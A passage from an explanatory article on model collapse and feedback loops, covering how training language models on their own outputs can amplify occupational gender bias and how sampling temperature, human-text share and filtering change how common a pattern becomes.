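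A smaller experiment found more growth. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on biographies it had completed. They measured how differently it recognized men's and women's occupations. Over five rounds, the score for this gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38, even though human-written openings made up nearly half of the training text.

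Perplexity on the training text fell from 16.07 to 10.55 over the same rounds, an improvement that the paper presents as a sign that bias grows before a model visibly deteriorates. But perplexity was measured on each round's own generated text, which may have become easier to predict, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32%. The gap grew less, and less steadily, when each round started from a fresh model. When the model wrote whole biographies from examples and kept training on them, the gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round but was back to 13.45 by the fifth. The study therefore shows that bias can grow without any reward for it, but not that it usually does.

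### What separates growth from stability

How a program samples the output matters even if every model learns perfectly. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which each model's output passes through the temperature formula before it joins the training data. Suppose people choose one wording 60% of the time and another 40%, and the program samples at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the share at which the more common wording settles.

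| Share of model output in the training data | Rate in training data | Rate in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 69% |
| 20% | 63% | 74% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, every figure would be 60%. This matches Taori and Hashimoto's result that quotation marks multiplied under beam search but hardly increased under top-p sampling.

How much human text is enough is less clear. Marchi and colleagues prove that enough of it keeps the loop close to a stable point, but their proof requires a ratio of human to model text that rises steeply with the number of possible outputs, faster than an earlier analysis had implied. The proof shows only that this ratio is sufficient, so a much smaller one might also work.

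Selection between rounds can make a pattern more common at any temperature. If a filter keeps 60% of the outputs that contain a pattern and 20% of the others, it triples the pattern's odds in every round. Without human text, a pattern that starts at 1% would reach 71% after five rounds. If half of the training data in each round were human text, the pattern would level off at about half of the output. The repeated DPO in Roe and colleagues' experiment works similarly, because every round rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the first. Developers can also use a filter to reduce a pattern they already know their models overuse, by removing texts that contain it.
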